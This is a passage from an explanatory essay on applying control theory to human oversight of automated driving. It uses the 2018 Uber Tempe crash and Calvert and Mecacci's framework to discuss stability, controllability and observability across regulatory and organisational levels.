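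Such a diagram works best as a checklist if designers ask of each arrow what carries the influence, how long it takes, and who would notice if it stopped. For example, one arrow might run from government to the companies testing automated cars. Before the crash, this influence was very weak. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test, and federal safety self-assessments were voluntary. By the time of the final report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. After the crash, Arizona's governor took eight days to suspend Uber's testing, although Uber had already stopped by itself. Details like these let people check the claim that "government influences manufacturers" and fix the gap they find.

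### What control theory would add

Calvert and Mecacci explicitly leave the development of control theory to future work. Their title promises a "conceptual control system description", which is accurate.

A formal analysis would need variables that describe the state of the whole system and equations for how they change, including the delays. Engineers could then check whether the system is stable (the effects of disturbances die away), controllable (the available commands can bring it to any chosen state) and observable (its signals are enough to work out its state).

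Parts of the driving hierarchy already allow this kind of analysis. The lane-keeping example gave a stability condition, and the stopping-distance table can be used to check something closely related to controllability. With 22 m left, no command that Uber's rules allowed could have stopped the car.

The concept of observability is useful for the outer loops, even without equations. The information that Uber's managers usually examined could look the same whether an operator watched the road or television. The operator in Tempe had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The example of the two Level 2 drivers with identical trips showed the same difficulty for tracing.

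Calvert built his 2025 framework through conceptual synthesis, by reviewing research on defence, driving and healthcare, comparing related concepts and deriving principles. This method can organise a scattered literature, but it does not produce equations for how a system changes over time. The supervisory layer that Suryana and colleagues tested in the same year comes closer because it acts on a simulated car with a working controller, but its successful runs behind one cyclist do not prove stability.

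Equations for the outer levels might not be worth having yet. Nobody knows how to write one for a legislature, and invented parameters already caused trouble in the simulation of a car overtaking a cyclist. Rough estimates of delay are often enough. Leveson points out that safety standards can take years to change, and that organisations commonly deal with such delays by giving more responsibility to lower levels, which get information sooner. An engineer can see that this is necessary just by comparing those years with the weeks or months a company needs to change its software.
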